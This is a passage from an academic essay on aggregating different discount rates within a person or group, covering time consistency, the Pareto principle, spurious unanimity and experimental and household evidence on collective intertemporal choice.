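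Dropping past selves preserves time invariance here, because at date 1 the two remaining selves value the present and the next date at 1 and 1.5, as the three selves did at date 0. Keeping self 0 preserves time consistency instead, but a reduced weight may not be enough. In this choice, self 0 needs about 86 per cent of its original weight for the 12 to be chosen at date 1, and only its full weight guarantees that no plan is reversed.

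But consistency is no reason to prefer the bottom row to the top one. Letting only the current self vote is also consistent, because the selves share a discount factor and each agrees with its predecessor about everything still to come. Consistency requires giving past selves a vote only if future selves have one too.

### Whether past selves have a claim

Governments face a version of this question when they plan for several generations. In a 1968 model of Paul Samuelson's, people live for two periods and the planner adds up the lifetime utilities of everyone born from now on. The sum leaves out people who are already old, so each period the planner wants them to consume nothing, although when they were young it planned to provide for their old age. Calvo and Obstfeld (1985), in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*, use this example to explain why a planner must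 count the living correctly.

Calvo and Obstfeld show that the planner is also time-inconsistent if it measures living people's remaining utility from today and unborn people's from birth, which seems a natural approach. Suppose each person has a discount factor of 0.5 and logarithmic utility, and the planner cares equally about every generation. Ann is born at date 0 and Ben at date 1, and the planner must divide £90 between them at date 1. At date 0, the planner gives Ann's utility at date 1 half weight because it is one period away. It gives Ben's full weight because it measures his utility from his birth. It therefore plans to give Ann £30 and Ben £60. At date 1, both are alive, so the planner measures both their utilities from that date and wants to give them £45 each.

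Calvo and Obstfeld discount each person's utility back to that person's birth, even if the person is already alive at the date of decision. Ann's enjoyment at date 1 then counts half at every date of decision, and the plan of £30 and £60 stands. The planner's total at date 0 equals its total at any later date plus the utility that people have enjoyed in between. Nobody can change that past utility at the later date, so a plan that maximises the first total must also maximise the second. The published version, *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes* (Calvo and Obstfeld, 1988), attributes the inconsistency of the rejected criteria to the reasons Strotz gave.

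This is Millner and Heal's rule with a separate starting date for each person, since Ann's weight falls by her own discount factor in every period after her birth. Starting at birth avoids the arbitrary choice of a first day, but it also gives Ann less weight merely because she is older. Calvo and Obstfeld admit that the discounting may look unnatural.

Their planner has an easier task than a person with successive selves. Ann cares only about her own consumption, so the planner can drop her after her death without changing any decision. Self 0 in the three-date example, however, cares about dates 1 and 2. Keeping its vote means honouring the wishes of someone who is gone about events they will not experience, as a court does when it enforces a will.

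In *The social discount rate* (2004), Andrew Caplin and John Leahy allow for people who later regret having spent so much in the past, and argue that policymakers should therefore be more patient than private citizens. Suppose each of the three selves discounts the past as it discounts the future, so that self 2 values dates 0, 1 and 2 at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Self 0, deciding alone, counts date 2 a quarter as much as date 0. If all three selves have equal weight, the two dates count the same. Self 0's choice is Pareto optimal because any change would be worse for self 0. But it is the most short-sighted Pareto optimum, since every other one gives some weight to a self who would have liked more saving.

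That is a strong argument for listening to future selves, provided that people do discount their past, but a much weaker one for listening to past selves. The problem of the changing electorate also remains. With these backward-looking selves, the group at date 0 prefers 10 units at date 1 to 11 units at date 2, by 20 to 19.25, but without self 0 it prefers the 11 units, by 16.5 to 15.

In Ray, Vellodi and Wang's *Backward Discounting*, future selves have no direct say in the choice of a plan, but each current self judges the plan partly by how its future selves will judge it, and so takes some of their regret into account.

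Strotz doubted that these questions had answers, but made a practical suggestion. A person today is as good a judge as anyone of how to divide resources between their selves of ten and twenty years' time, since no such division gives today's self immediate pleasure. Strotz would therefore allow people to bind themselves if the commitment took effect a couple of years later, and would worry about commitments that benefit the present self now and harm a later one. This gives a past self authority when it was impartial, which seems a better reason to defer to it than that it came first. The rule would cover a pension started at thirty, but not a loan for a holiday next week.

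Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that there may not be separate selves to arbitrate between. Suppose someone puts their money into an account they cannot touch until next year. On Strotz's reading, today's self gains and next month's self, who would have spent the money, loses. On Gul and Pesendorfer's reading, one person with stable preferences avoids a temptation that would be too hard to resist, and is better off at both dates. Both readings fit the same choices, so such behaviour cannot show whether a past self has overruled a later one or helped it.

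### Equilibrium planning with many discount rates

Mathematicians have recently applied sophisticated planning to groups whose members discount at different rates. The members all exist at the same time, and the players in the game are the group's planners at successive dates.

As an example of such a game, suppose Constantine and Patience own an asset that yields 10 units of utility if they sell it now, 15 in the next period, 22.5 in the one after and 33.75 in the last, when they have to sell. With equal weights, these sales are worth 10, 9.75, 10.01 and 10.75 today, so they would like to bind themselves to wait until the end. But one period before the end, they would sell, because selling gives 22.5 and waiting is worth only 21.94. If they foresee this, they would sell a period earlier, and by the same reasoning they sell now for 10. A naive couple plans to wait until the end but sells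 one period before it for 22.5. By the first day's ranking, this is slightly better than selling now, so foresight can make people worse off when they cannot bind themselves.

*On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (Deng, Yu and Zhang, 2023) studies stopping decisions when the payoff fluctuates at random. The planner calculates the expected discounted payoff at each member's discount rate, applies a function $\phi$ to each result and averages them. If $\phi$ is linear, this is the familiar weighted sum. If $\phi$ flattens out as payoffs rise, the impatient members count for more because their valuations are lower. In the extreme case, the planner follows the most impatient member.

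A stopping rule is a set of states, such as prices, at which to sell. To find an equilibrium, Deng and colleagues start with any rule and suppose that all later planners will follow it. If today's planner would strictly prefer to sell at some price outside the set, they add that price and repeat with the larger set. The set only grows, and it converges to a rule that no planner wants to depart from. Selling at every price is always an equilibrium, since a planner gains nothing by waiting if later planners will sell at once.

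There may be many other equilibria. Deng and colleagues give conditions under which one equilibrium is at least as good as all the rest at every price. In other cases no such equilibrium exists, which can happen, for instance, when $\phi$ caps how much any one member's valuation can count. The planner then needs a reason other than time consistency to choose between stable rules. Deng and colleagues say that their analysis also covers one person who is unsure which discount rate to use.

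In *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates*, Cao, Guan and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of function for a firm that pays dividends to shareholders who differ in patience. They look for barrier equilibria, where the firm pays out all surplus above a certain level and nothing below it. There is exactly one such equilibrium when $\phi$ is linear and, under a mild condition, when $\phi$ is exponential. There is none when $\phi$ is a power function or a logarithm.

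This is because a dividend paid today adds the same amount to every shareholder's valuation. With a linear function, this leaves the weight on each discount rate unchanged. With an exponential function, the dividend shrinks all the weights in the same proportion, so their relative sizes stay the same. With a logarithm, the dividend shifts weight between the patient and impatient shareholders, so how the planner evaluates the next payment depends on how large the last one was.

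Both papers cite Jackson and Yariv, and Millner and Heal, for the claim that fair aggregation generally leads to time inconsistency. This claim does not account for planners who let the weights change over time. The planners in these models apply the same distribution of discount rates again at every date. That may be the right assumption for the firm, since its shareholders change. In Cao and colleagues' numerical examples, the barrier rises with the proportion of patient shareholders, so the firm keeps more of its surplus before paying anything out.

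## Which unanimous judgements deserve respect

Constantine and Patience both want the change $(+42, -130, +100)$, and agreements like this one rule out compromise discount factors in Jackson and Yariv's theorem. But although they agree about the change as a whole, they disagree about each half of it. The change combines two trades. The first gives up 65 units in the middle period for 42 now, and the second gives up another 65 in the middle period for 100 in the last. They value the trades as follows:

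| | Discount factor | First trade (+42, −65, 0) | Second trade (0, −65, +100) | Both trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine | 0.5 | +9.5 | −7.5 | +2 |
| Patience | 0.8 | −10 | +12 | +2 |
| Adviser | 0.65 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Constantine wants the first trade and accepts the second only to get it, while Patience wants the second and accepts the first. If this kind of unanimity carries less weight than agreement about each trade, an adviser who uses a compromise discount factor does little wrong by refusing the pair.

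### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his main example, a poor country can have a free bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end their country's backward way of life. The others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave their traditions intact. The two groups cannot both be right about what the bridge will do.

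In a second version, everyone knows for certain that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the old way of life to end but dislike the poor becoming more comfortable, because they think people who are better off will demand more political influence. The "sentimentalists" want the poor to be more comfortable but regret losing the old way of life. Each group supports the bridge because it thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other. This example has the same structure as the table.

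Mongin argues that a shared preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to act. It may reflect mere taste, or go against people's own good, as when a smoker prefers to keep smoking. The observer must therefore look at people's reasons. If these conflict, the observer needs a way to decide between them, which the Pareto principle doesn't supply. The observer may still favour the bridge, but only by siding with one group.

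This argument is more convincing for the first bridge than for the second. Once the first bridge opens, at least one group will discover that it supported something it did not want. The second bridge will surprise nobody, and neither Constantine nor Patience is mistaken about the three-period change. Their agreement resembles an ordinary bargain, in which each side gives up one thing for another it values more. The observer need not decide whose reasons are better, because both sets favour the same choice. An adviser who blocks the change leaves each of them 2 units worse off and cannot point to an error by either.

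Mongin separates the Pareto principle from two others that people often confuse with it. The first, democratic sovereignty, requires a government to carry out what its citizens unanimously decide, whatever their reasons. The second requires choosing an option that increases everyone's welfare. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) rejects the Pareto principle as an "ill-begotten hybrid" of the two, because it links what people prefer to what is good. Members of a household who were overruled could appeal to the first principle because they had made a joint decision, and to the second because they could plausibly say that they were worse off.

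Motives within one person have a weaker claim on both counts, because a motive does not vote and it is unclear whether it has any welfare apart from the person's. The person might still object to being overruled, but the adviser was combining the motives to work out what the person wants overall.

Mongin concedes that whether unanimity is spurious depends on how we describe people's reasons. We could say that Constantine and Patience have the same reason, that the change raises their discounted total. The split into two equal sacrifices is also somewhat arbitrary, but the pattern in the table is the same as long as the first trade takes between 52.5 and 80 of the 130 units.

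Everyone does accept some three-period changes for the same reason. Chambers and Echenique, in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, start from the fact that anyone who discounts the future would like to move a unit of utility from the next period to this one, and would rather make that gain now than one period later. The difference between making it now and making it later is the change $(+1, -2, +1)$, which is worth $(1-\delta)^2$ to someone with discount factor $\delta$. Every discounter therefore accepts it, including an adviser with a compromise factor, and every discounter likes its first half, $(+1, -1, 0)$, and dislikes its second, $(0, -1, +1)$.

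### Swapping discount factors

One way to screen out spurious unanimity is to check whether the selves would still agree if they exchanged discount factors. Hayashi and Lombardi propose this test as consensus Pareto, and Billot and Qu propose it as impartial Pareto. Both conditions combine each self's tastes with each self's discounting, and require the aggregate to follow a preference only if it holds for every combination.

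In Billot and Qu's example, Ana and Bob are deciding whether to have a child. With one choice of numbers, life with a baby is worth 1.96 to Ana and −1.9 to Bob, and life with a grown-up child is worth −2 to Ana and 18 to Bob. Ana's discount factor is 0.99 and Bob's is 0.1. The discounted total is −0.02 for Ana and −0.1 for Bob, so neither wants a child. If they swapped discount factors, the totals would be 1.76 and 15.92, and both would want one. An adviser who averaged their tastes would favour having the child at any discount factor, because the average values are positive at both stages, 0.03 for life with a baby and 8 for life with a grown-up child.

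Hayashi and Lombardi defend the test by arguing that upbringing, education and income shape how patient people are. People cannot be fully accountable for such differences, so a policy should not win merely because of them. One objection is that Ana with Bob's patience does not exist, and an adviser should answer to actual people. Billot and Qu reply that their condition concerns how a society ought to decide. They also give an alternative that uses only actual preferences and leads to the same rules. It makes unanimity binding when both streams are constant, or when everyone gets the same utility from everything in them.

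If the aggregate need not be stationary, these rules average the selves' tastes and, separately, their discounts at each delay. If it must be stationary, Hayashi and Lombardi show that it can still average the tastes but must take its discount factor from one of the selves. They assume that all the discount factors differ and that no self's utility function is a combination of the others'. If the rule must also treat the selves alike and respond smoothly to changes in their preferences, it weights their tastes equally and always picks the discount factor of the same rank, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. Suppose Constantine cares about food and Patience about music. An adviser could then value food and music equally and discount both by either 0.8 or 0.5, but not by anything in between.

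The test does not rule out Constantine and Patience's agreement when they have the same tastes. Swapping their discount factors turns each into the other, so both still want the three-period change. Billot and Qu acknowledge that their condition is then equivalent to the ordinary Pareto principle. The test detects agreement that depends on how tastes and discount factors are paired, but the agreement in the table comes from the discount factors alone.

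### Respecting agreement about two dates at a time

Billot and Qu weaken the principle further to allow a compromise discount factor. They apply their impartial condition only to streams that differ in at most the first two periods. A stationary aggregate that meets this condition discounts exponentially, and its factor is a weighted average of the selves' factors. An adviser can therefore use 0.65. Any other fixed later period could replace the second. If the condition covers more periods, the aggregate can become present-biased, and Billot and Qu find that the bias grows with the number of periods covered.

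They defend the restriction as a form of altruism between two generations, which is hard to apply to Monday and Tuesday in one person's life. The two trades suggest a better defence. Under the restriction, the adviser must respect the selves' agreement about a single exchange between two dates, but need not respect their agreement about a package when they disagree about its parts. Whether this is enough depends on whether the bargain between Constantine and Patience deserved respect.

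A weighted average of discount factors also depends on the length of a period. Over half a period, Constantine's and Patience's factors are about 0.707 and 0.894. Their average, 0.801, compounds to 0.641 over a full period, whereas their full-period factors average 0.65. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021), which applies a Pareto condition only to single dated rewards, makes the underlying point that discount factors multiply over time. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two factors, is 0.632 per period however finely one divides time. An adviser who uses it is stationary and never overrules both selves about a single dated reward, but still rejects the three-period change, which is worth −0.22 at that factor.

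### Consulting later selves

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, make unanimity harder to achieve by including later generations. Under their principle, a planner must follow a preference only if everyone in the present generation and every later one shares it. They mention that the later generations can also be read as a person's future selves, each of whom cares only about their own period and those after it.

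The three-period change then has opponents. In the middle period, what remains of the change is a loss of 130 followed by a gain of 100. Constantine will value this at −80 and Patience at −50, so an adviser who rejects the change no longer goes against everyone.

Feng and Ke require the planner to discount exponentially and to give every self at every date some positive weight. If the selves also discount exponentially, the permitted discount factors are:

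| Selves' tastes | Number of periods | Permitted factors | For Constantine and Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Finite | Above the least patient self's | Above 0.5 |
| Independent of one another | Finite | Above the most patient self's | Above 0.8 |
| Identical or independent | Infinite | Above the most patient self's and below 1 | Between 0.8 and 1 |

If the selves are present-biased, similar limits apply to the values that their discount factors approach at long delays. With finitely many periods, the lower limits hold only if the horizon is long enough. Feng and Ke conclude that near-zero discount rates for public policy, like the one in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, are justifiable.

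The lower limits arise because later selves can only add value to later dates. If today's selves have weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, they give the next period a value of $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, and that period's selves add their own weight. The planner's discount factor is the total, so it must be greater than the lowest $\delta_i$.

To discount by a factor of 0.65 per period over three periods, the planner could give today's Constantine a weight of 0.8 and today's Patience 0.2. Together they value the next period at 0.56, so that period's selves need a combined weight of 0.09. If they share that weight equally, the selves from the first two periods value the last period at 0.3865, so the last period's selves need a combined weight of 0.036. The three periods then have values of 1, 0.65 and 0.4225, as exponential discounting requires.

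When tastes differ, the planner's values for food and music must both fall by the same factor each period. Counting only today's Patience, music next period is worth 0.8 of music now. Next period's Patience adds to that value, so the planner's factor must be greater than 0.8.

These weights are chosen to produce the desired factor, and nothing about the selves explains why those in the next period should have a combined weight of 0.09 when today's have 1. The requirement that everyone have positive weight is also weaker than it sounds. Patience discounts the future less than the planner does, so if the planner uses 0.65 and the plan reaches fifty periods ahead, today's Patience can have at most about 0.00003 of today's weight. With infinitely many periods, no positive weight is small enough, so the limit rises to 0.8.

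Feng and Ke's solution is also available only to someone who thinks that tomorrow's selves have their own say. If Constantine and Patience are motives that persist through time, the same two parties who approved the plan will bear the loss in the middle period, and they took that loss into account when they approved it.

### Ranking fewer streams

An adviser could also keep the Pareto principle and rank streams only where it applies. Chambers and Echenique compare three criteria for someone who has a set of discount factors and doesn't want to rely on just one. The Pareto criterion ranks one stream at least as high as another only if its discounted value is at least as great at every factor. The utilitarian criterion ranks streams by a weighted sum of their discounted values. The maxmin criterion is the scaled worst-off rule, which multiplies each discounted value by $1-\delta$ and ranks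 streams by the lowest result.

The Pareto, utilitarian and maxmin criteria can give three different answers to the choice between 10 now and 15 in the next period. The Pareto criterion does not rank the two, because Constantine and Patience disagree. As before, the utilitarian criterion with equal weights ranks the 10 higher, and the maxmin criterion ranks the 15 higher.

The Pareto criterion follows every unanimous preference. Like majority rule, it passes Jackson and Yariv's test of consistency. Their theorem doesn't cover the criterion because it doesn't assign each stream a number. But the criterion cannot rank streams when the selves disagree, and Chambers and Echenique note that this creates a bias towards the status quo, because people tend to keep what they have when they cannot rank the alternatives.

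Unanimity also depends on which discount factors are in the set. Adding every factor between 0.5 and 0.8 removes the unanimous support for the three-period change, just as adding a third self with a factor of 0.65 did. An adviser who uses 0.65 then agrees with every preference that the whole set shares, but unanimity can now fail because of motives that the person may not have.

The maxmin criterion ranks every stream but satisfies only a weakened form of stationarity. If a stream is at least as good as receiving some constant amount for ever, it remains so when one period of that amount is added to the start of both. Koopmans's condition requires the ranking to be preserved for any common first outcome. Chambers and Echenique defend the weaker version by arguing that a person may like smooth streams, and some first outcomes would make one stream smoother than the other.

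*Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) adjusts this cautious rule so that some discount factors count for more than others. The adjusted rule adds a number $c(\delta)$ to the value at each factor before taking the lowest, so a factor with a large $c$ seldom determines the result. If Constantine's factor has a $c$ of 0 and Patience's has a $c$ of 2, the 10 scores 4 and the 15 scores 3.75, which reverses the maxmin choice. Dong-Xuan and Bich acknowledge that someone who follows their rule is time-inconsistent.

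### One reward at an uncertain date

Stationarity, unanimity and a real compromise are compatible when every option is a single reward that arrives at an uncertain date. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, call such an option a time lottery. Its certainty equivalent for a self is the definite date that the self finds as good as the lottery.

Suppose a reward arrives either now or in ten periods, with equal probability. Constantine finds this lottery as good as getting the reward for certain after 1.0 periods, and Patience as good as getting it for certain after 2.6. Mu and colleagues' rule averages these dates, called certainty equivalents, so with equal weights the pair treats the lottery like a certain reward after 1.8 periods. Delaying the lottery by five periods adds five to both certainty equivalents and to their average, so delaying two lotteries equally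 never changes their order. If both selves prefer one of two lotteries for the same reward, its certainty equivalent is earlier for each of them, so its average is also earlier and the pair prefers it too.

To compare rewards of different sizes, the pair also needs a discount rate $r$. If self $i$ has the discount rate $r_i$ and the weight $\lambda_i$ in the average, unanimity requires

$$\frac{1}{r} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{r_i}.$$

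With equal weights, this gives Constantine and Patience a discount factor of about 0.71. Mu and colleagues consider selves who share a utility function and maximise expected discounted utility. They prove that a stationary rule for such selves must have this form if it respects unanimity, favours larger and earlier rewards, and is continuous.

This requires giving up the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which is better. If the pair must also satisfy this axiom, it has to match one of the selves, so the result is again dictatorship, even without consumption streams.

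The solution does not extend to whole streams because it amounts to multiplying the selves' valuations, each raised to a fixed power. Delaying a single reward multiplies each self's valuation by a constant, so it multiplies the product by a constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding the same first outcome to two streams adds a constant to each self's valuations, which can change which product is larger. This is why adding 100 units to both options reversed the earlier choice between 10 now and 15.5 next period.

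### Whether impatience should count at all

All these principles treat the selves' discount factors as deserving some respect. Some philosophers deny this. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that we have no reason to care less about something merely because it comes later, and John Rawls agreed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Dong-Xuan and Bich cite Sidgwick and Frank Ramsey for the corresponding claim that all generations deserve equal consideration. Sidgwick and Rawls both allow people to give less weight to future benefits when those benefits are uncertain, but this reason applies equally to all of a person's motives.

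Derek Parfit's support is less straightforward. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that people who think rationality requires equal concern for one's whole future must condemn a bias towards the near. But he also thought that someone could reasonably care less about a distant future self if few memories, intentions and character traits connected the two.

If pure time preference is a mistake, the adviser should use a factor of 1 for both Constantine and Patience. Their disagreement then disappears, and so does the need to choose between consistency and fairness. The adviser adds up the person's utility over a lifetime and accepts the three-period change, for a total gain of 12. But this adviser also chooses 11 in the next period over 10 now. Constantine values that 11 at 5.5 and Patience values it at 8.8, so both want the 10. The adviser therefore overrules them on a single exchange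 between two dates, where their agreement is not spurious by any of the tests above.

One defence of the adviser is Mongin's distinction between preference and welfare. A person can prefer what is worse for them, as the smoker does, and someone who waits gets 11 units of enjoyment instead of 10. The selves of the next period would also agree with the adviser.

Economists face a similar choice when they assess the welfare of someone with inconsistent preferences. Some use the Pareto criterion and others use long-run utility, which leaves out the person's present bias. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, object that the first leaves some options unranked and the second violates the Pareto principle. Correcting a person's impatience therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle even when the correction is milder than Sidgwick's.

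It is also unclear whether a motive can make the mistake Sidgwick described. His claim is about how a person ought to care about their life as a whole, and an urge to spend money today contains no judgement about that. Someone who accepts Sidgwick's argument has reason to disregard both Constantine and Patience on timing, since even Patience's discount factor of 0.8 is impatient. They would then replace the combined ranking with their own considered view of what their future is worth.

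## Evidence from laboratories and households

People often have to choose for others who differ in patience. Jackson and Yariv ran an experiment to see whether people who do this become inconsistent even when everyone they choose for discounts at a constant rate. They gave the group members artificial discount factors instead of using real delays. With real delays, some members might already have been inconsistent, and someone paid a month late could have drawn on savings in the meantime, so the delay might not have changed when they consumed.

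### Choosing for others with coloured tokens

At the University of California, Los Angeles, 60 subjects each made 38 choices between two options for a group of three. Blue, red and grey tokens stood for consumption at the first, second and third dates. A group member with the discount factor $\delta$ could exchange a blue token for 1 cent, a red one for $\delta$ cents and a grey one for $\delta^2$ cents. After each choice, every subject received the payoff that someone else's choice gave to a randomly selected member, so nobody's choice affected their own payment.

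In one pair of choices, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2 and the second 0.9. The third member got 80 cents whatever the subject chose.

| Option | First member | Second member | Total for the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 blue tokens | 105 | 105 | 210 |
| 160 red tokens | 32 | 144 | 176 |
| 105 red tokens | 21 | 94.5 | 115.5 |
| 160 grey tokens | 6.4 | 129.6 | 136 |

Someone who adds up the payoffs takes the 105 when it comes at the first date, but takes the 160 when both options come one date later. More than a third of the subjects did this. Over several such pairs, three-quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and only one subject chose the same way every time. The others had the opposite bias or a mixture of the two. Jackson and Yariv reported the same proportions in their 2014 article. Because a single switch was enough to count a subject as inconsistent, the direction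 of the switches is more informative than the fact that only one subject never switched.

Just under a third of the subjects acted as if they cared only about the total payoff. The rest also disliked inequality, most of them only mildly. Someone who disliked it enough would take the 105 in both choices above, because it always leaves the members closer together. But the subjects who cared most about inequality were not consistent overall and tended to switch in both directions. Few seemed to follow the worst-off rule. When two choices differed only in which option was best under that rule, 4 per cent of subjects responded to the difference.

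In the main sessions, subjects saw only what each option was worth to each member. The choices came in random order, with no indication that one was a delayed version of another. In control sessions, Jackson and Yariv showed subjects the tokens and discount factors instead, and found no statistically significant difference in their choices. The experiment is good evidence that people roughly add up payoffs when they choose for others, which produces present bias when the members discount differently. It is much weaker evidence about how people handle their own motives, because a subject who gives up one stranger's money for another's has no personal stake in either.

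### Going back to a plan

Millner and Heal object that the subjects never revisited an earlier plan, so the experiment tested stationarity, not time consistency. A test of time consistency would require subjects to choose between two streams with the same first outcome, wait while the group received that outcome, and then choose again between what remained of the two streams.

Suppose a planner in the token example starts with equal weights and chooses 160 at the third date over 105 at the second. Once the first date has passed, the choice is between 105 now and 160 at the next date. A planner who still uses equal weights takes the 105 and breaks the plan. If the planner instead changes the weights by Millner and Heal's rule, the patient member now gets 82 per cent of the weight, which makes the 160 worth about 124, and the planner waits. Both planners make the same choices on the first day,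 so Jackson and Yariv's results cannot distinguish between them.

Halevy ran an experiment that could make this distinction, although the subjects chose for themselves. They were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia who came to weekly tutorials, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. Halevy found out how much they would need to be paid

- in one week, to give up $100 now;
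- in five weeks, to give up $100 in four weeks;
- in one week, to give up $100 now, when asked again four weeks later.

The student's choices are stationary if the first two answers match, time-invariant if the first and third match, and time-consistent if the second and third match. Answers of $103, $101 and $103 are the textbook case of present bias and satisfy only time invariance.

In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether the student's earlier or later answer about weeks four and five would count. Students might have repeated their earlier answer to hedge against the toss, so Halevy ran a second experiment in which only the final answers counted. It had a gap of five weeks, and students did not know that they would face the same choice again.

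| Properties that a student's choices satisfied | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Time consistency only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| Stationarity only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Time invariance only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |
| Number of students | 117 | 59 |

Almost half of the students in the main experiment were time-consistent, or 60 per cent if one ignores differences of a dollar. Millner and Heal's objection matters in practice, because a test of stationarity alone would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students. Of these, 25 made stationary choices on the first day but later changed their minds, and the other 15 violated stationarity but kept to their choices.

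The results also fit poorly with the idea that people are weighted sums of steady motives. If the weights stay the same every day, a person should be present-biased and satisfy only time invariance, which describes 3 of the 117 students. If the weights change by Millner and Heal's rule, the person should be present-biased and satisfy only time consistency, which describes another 8. In the second experiment, the numbers are 5 and 1 out of 59. Some of the students who satisfied all three properties could still have had several motives, because motives with similar discount factors might change an answer by less than a dollar. Careless answers could have hidden the pattern in others. But most of the inconsistency in the experiment does not look like the kind that fixed weights produce.

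Halevy suggests that some students were short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment on at least one of the $100 lists, and only 4 of them were equally impatient on both dates. A student whose rent is due this week may be impatient now and patient a month later without any change in their motives. Others may have doubted at first that the experimenter would pay, and such doubt can make choices non-stationary but still consistent.

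Choices about money may also be a poor test of time inconsistency. Halevy reports that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found it in choices about effort but not about money, though he thinks differences in how they ran the two parts of the experiment may explain this result.

### What couples buy

Households make real decisions about consumption, and couples are the kind of group that Constantine and Patience represent. *Consume Now or Later* (Adams, Cherchye and colleagues, 2014) studied 2,083 Spanish couples from a national spending survey covering 1985 to 1997. The survey recorded each couple's spending on eight kinds of goods, such as food, clothing and petrol, in four consecutive quarters. The study excluded couples whose employment status or number of children changed during that time.

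Adams and colleagues tested the model without assuming a formula for utility. They counted a couple as fitting the model if any utility functions and discount factors would have made the couple's actual spending the best plan they could afford for the whole year. Nearly any spending can fit a loose enough model, so they also generated 1,000 random spending records for each couple and counted how many of those fitted.

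| Model | Couples that fit | Random records that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Same discount factor, fixed weights | 14% | 15% |
| Same discount factor, weights change at most once | 63% | 67% |
| Same discount factor, weights change up to three times | 98% | 99% |
| Different discount factors, fixed weights | 97% | 41% |

Only the last model describes couples better than it describes random spending. It usually requires only a small difference in patience, with quarterly discount factors no more than 0.02 apart for about three-quarters of the couples that fit. However, the comparison with random spending somewhat favors the model, because Adams and colleagues allowed couples any difference up to 0.1 but, for each couple that fit, tested the random records only with differences up to the smallest one that couple needed.

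Adams and colleagues conclude that households are time-inconsistent because their members differ in patience, but Millner and Heal read the same result as evidence that households are time-consistent. A couple that fits the successful model spent its money as if it made one plan for the year and kept it. The model's weights are fixed, but they apply to utility counted from the first quarter, which is equivalent to using Millner and Heal's changing weights.

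Millner and Heal's interpretation follows from the mathematics, and Adams and colleagues call these couples inconsistent only because they use Jackson and Yariv's definition. But the survey doesn't establish that couples keep their plans, because it doesn't record plans. A couple that revised its budget every quarter could also have produced records that fit the model. The model also assumes that couples foresee the whole year and can borrow and save freely. It can divide food and clothing between the two people in whatever way fits best, because the survey doesn't record who consumed what.

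Adams and colleagues also tested the model with one discount factor on the 189 people in the survey who lived alone. For couples, the share that fitted the model was 1 percentage point below the share of random records that did, while for people living alone it was 14 points above. This suggests that a person living alone is closer to one steady discounter than a couple is. But only about 30 per cent of people living alone fitted the model, if random records fitted about as often for them as for couples.

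Inner motives with different discount factors could explain some of the failures, but so could changing tastes, unexpected bills or seasonal spending. A fairer test of the inner-motives view would apply a model with two discount factors to single people and treat all consumption as shared by both motives.

### Groups that talk before they vote

A planner who adds up fixed preferences ignores the influence that members of real groups have on one another. Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and L'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, brought 60 people together in Rennes for three sessions, four weeks apart. In each session, the subjects said privately what sum at an earlier date they would value as much as €100 at a later one. They also made the same judgement in fixed groups of five about €500 to be shared equally. The groups held four anonymous straw polls and then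 a final vote, in which the median answer won.

Communicating through straw polls made the groups very patient. Denant-Boemont and colleagues classed 10 of the 12 groups as patient, meaning that in most decisions they would not accept less money to get it sooner. Only 30 per cent of individuals met this definition. The groups showed no significant violations of stationarity, time invariance or time consistency, while the individuals violated each property on at least one measure.

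Denant-Boemont and colleagues also simulated a planner who combined the members' private answers, and this planner was inconsistent too. They say this replicates Jackson and Yariv's finding. But Jackson and Yariv started with perfectly time-consistent members, whereas the people in Rennes were themselves inconsistent, so the planner's inconsistency may simply reflect theirs.

The groups became consistent by ceasing to discount, since anyone who treats all dates alike passes all three tests. This was hardly a compromise between patient and impatient members. The group decision matched most patient members' own answers more than four times out of six, but it did so for none of the impatient members. Half of the subjects mostly voted for amounts that differed from their private answers. They may have changed their minds or gone along with the others to reach a decision.

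The study had only 12 groups, and its subjects may have been unusually good at planning, since they had all agreed to attend three sessions over eight weeks. The choices also involved single payments, for which a compromise discount factor doesn't conflict with unanimity. Even so, the study suggests that the impossibility might be avoided if people's discount factors change, since the theorem takes them as given. A person can perhaps do something similar by thinking over a tempting purchase until they want it less. Their motives have then changed, so the adviser has less disagreement to resolve.

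### Looking for motives in the brain

Evidence that separate parts of the brain value the future differently would be the most direct support for inner motives. Jackson and Yariv cite brain-imaging studies as a reason to apply their result to individuals. The best known is *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), by Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen. They scanned people choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Some areas associated with reward, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the payments was available that day. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and relatively more so when people chose the later payment.

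McClure and colleagues concluded that one brain system favours immediate rewards and another evaluates rewards at every delay. These systems resemble the two selves whose combined preferences produce quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

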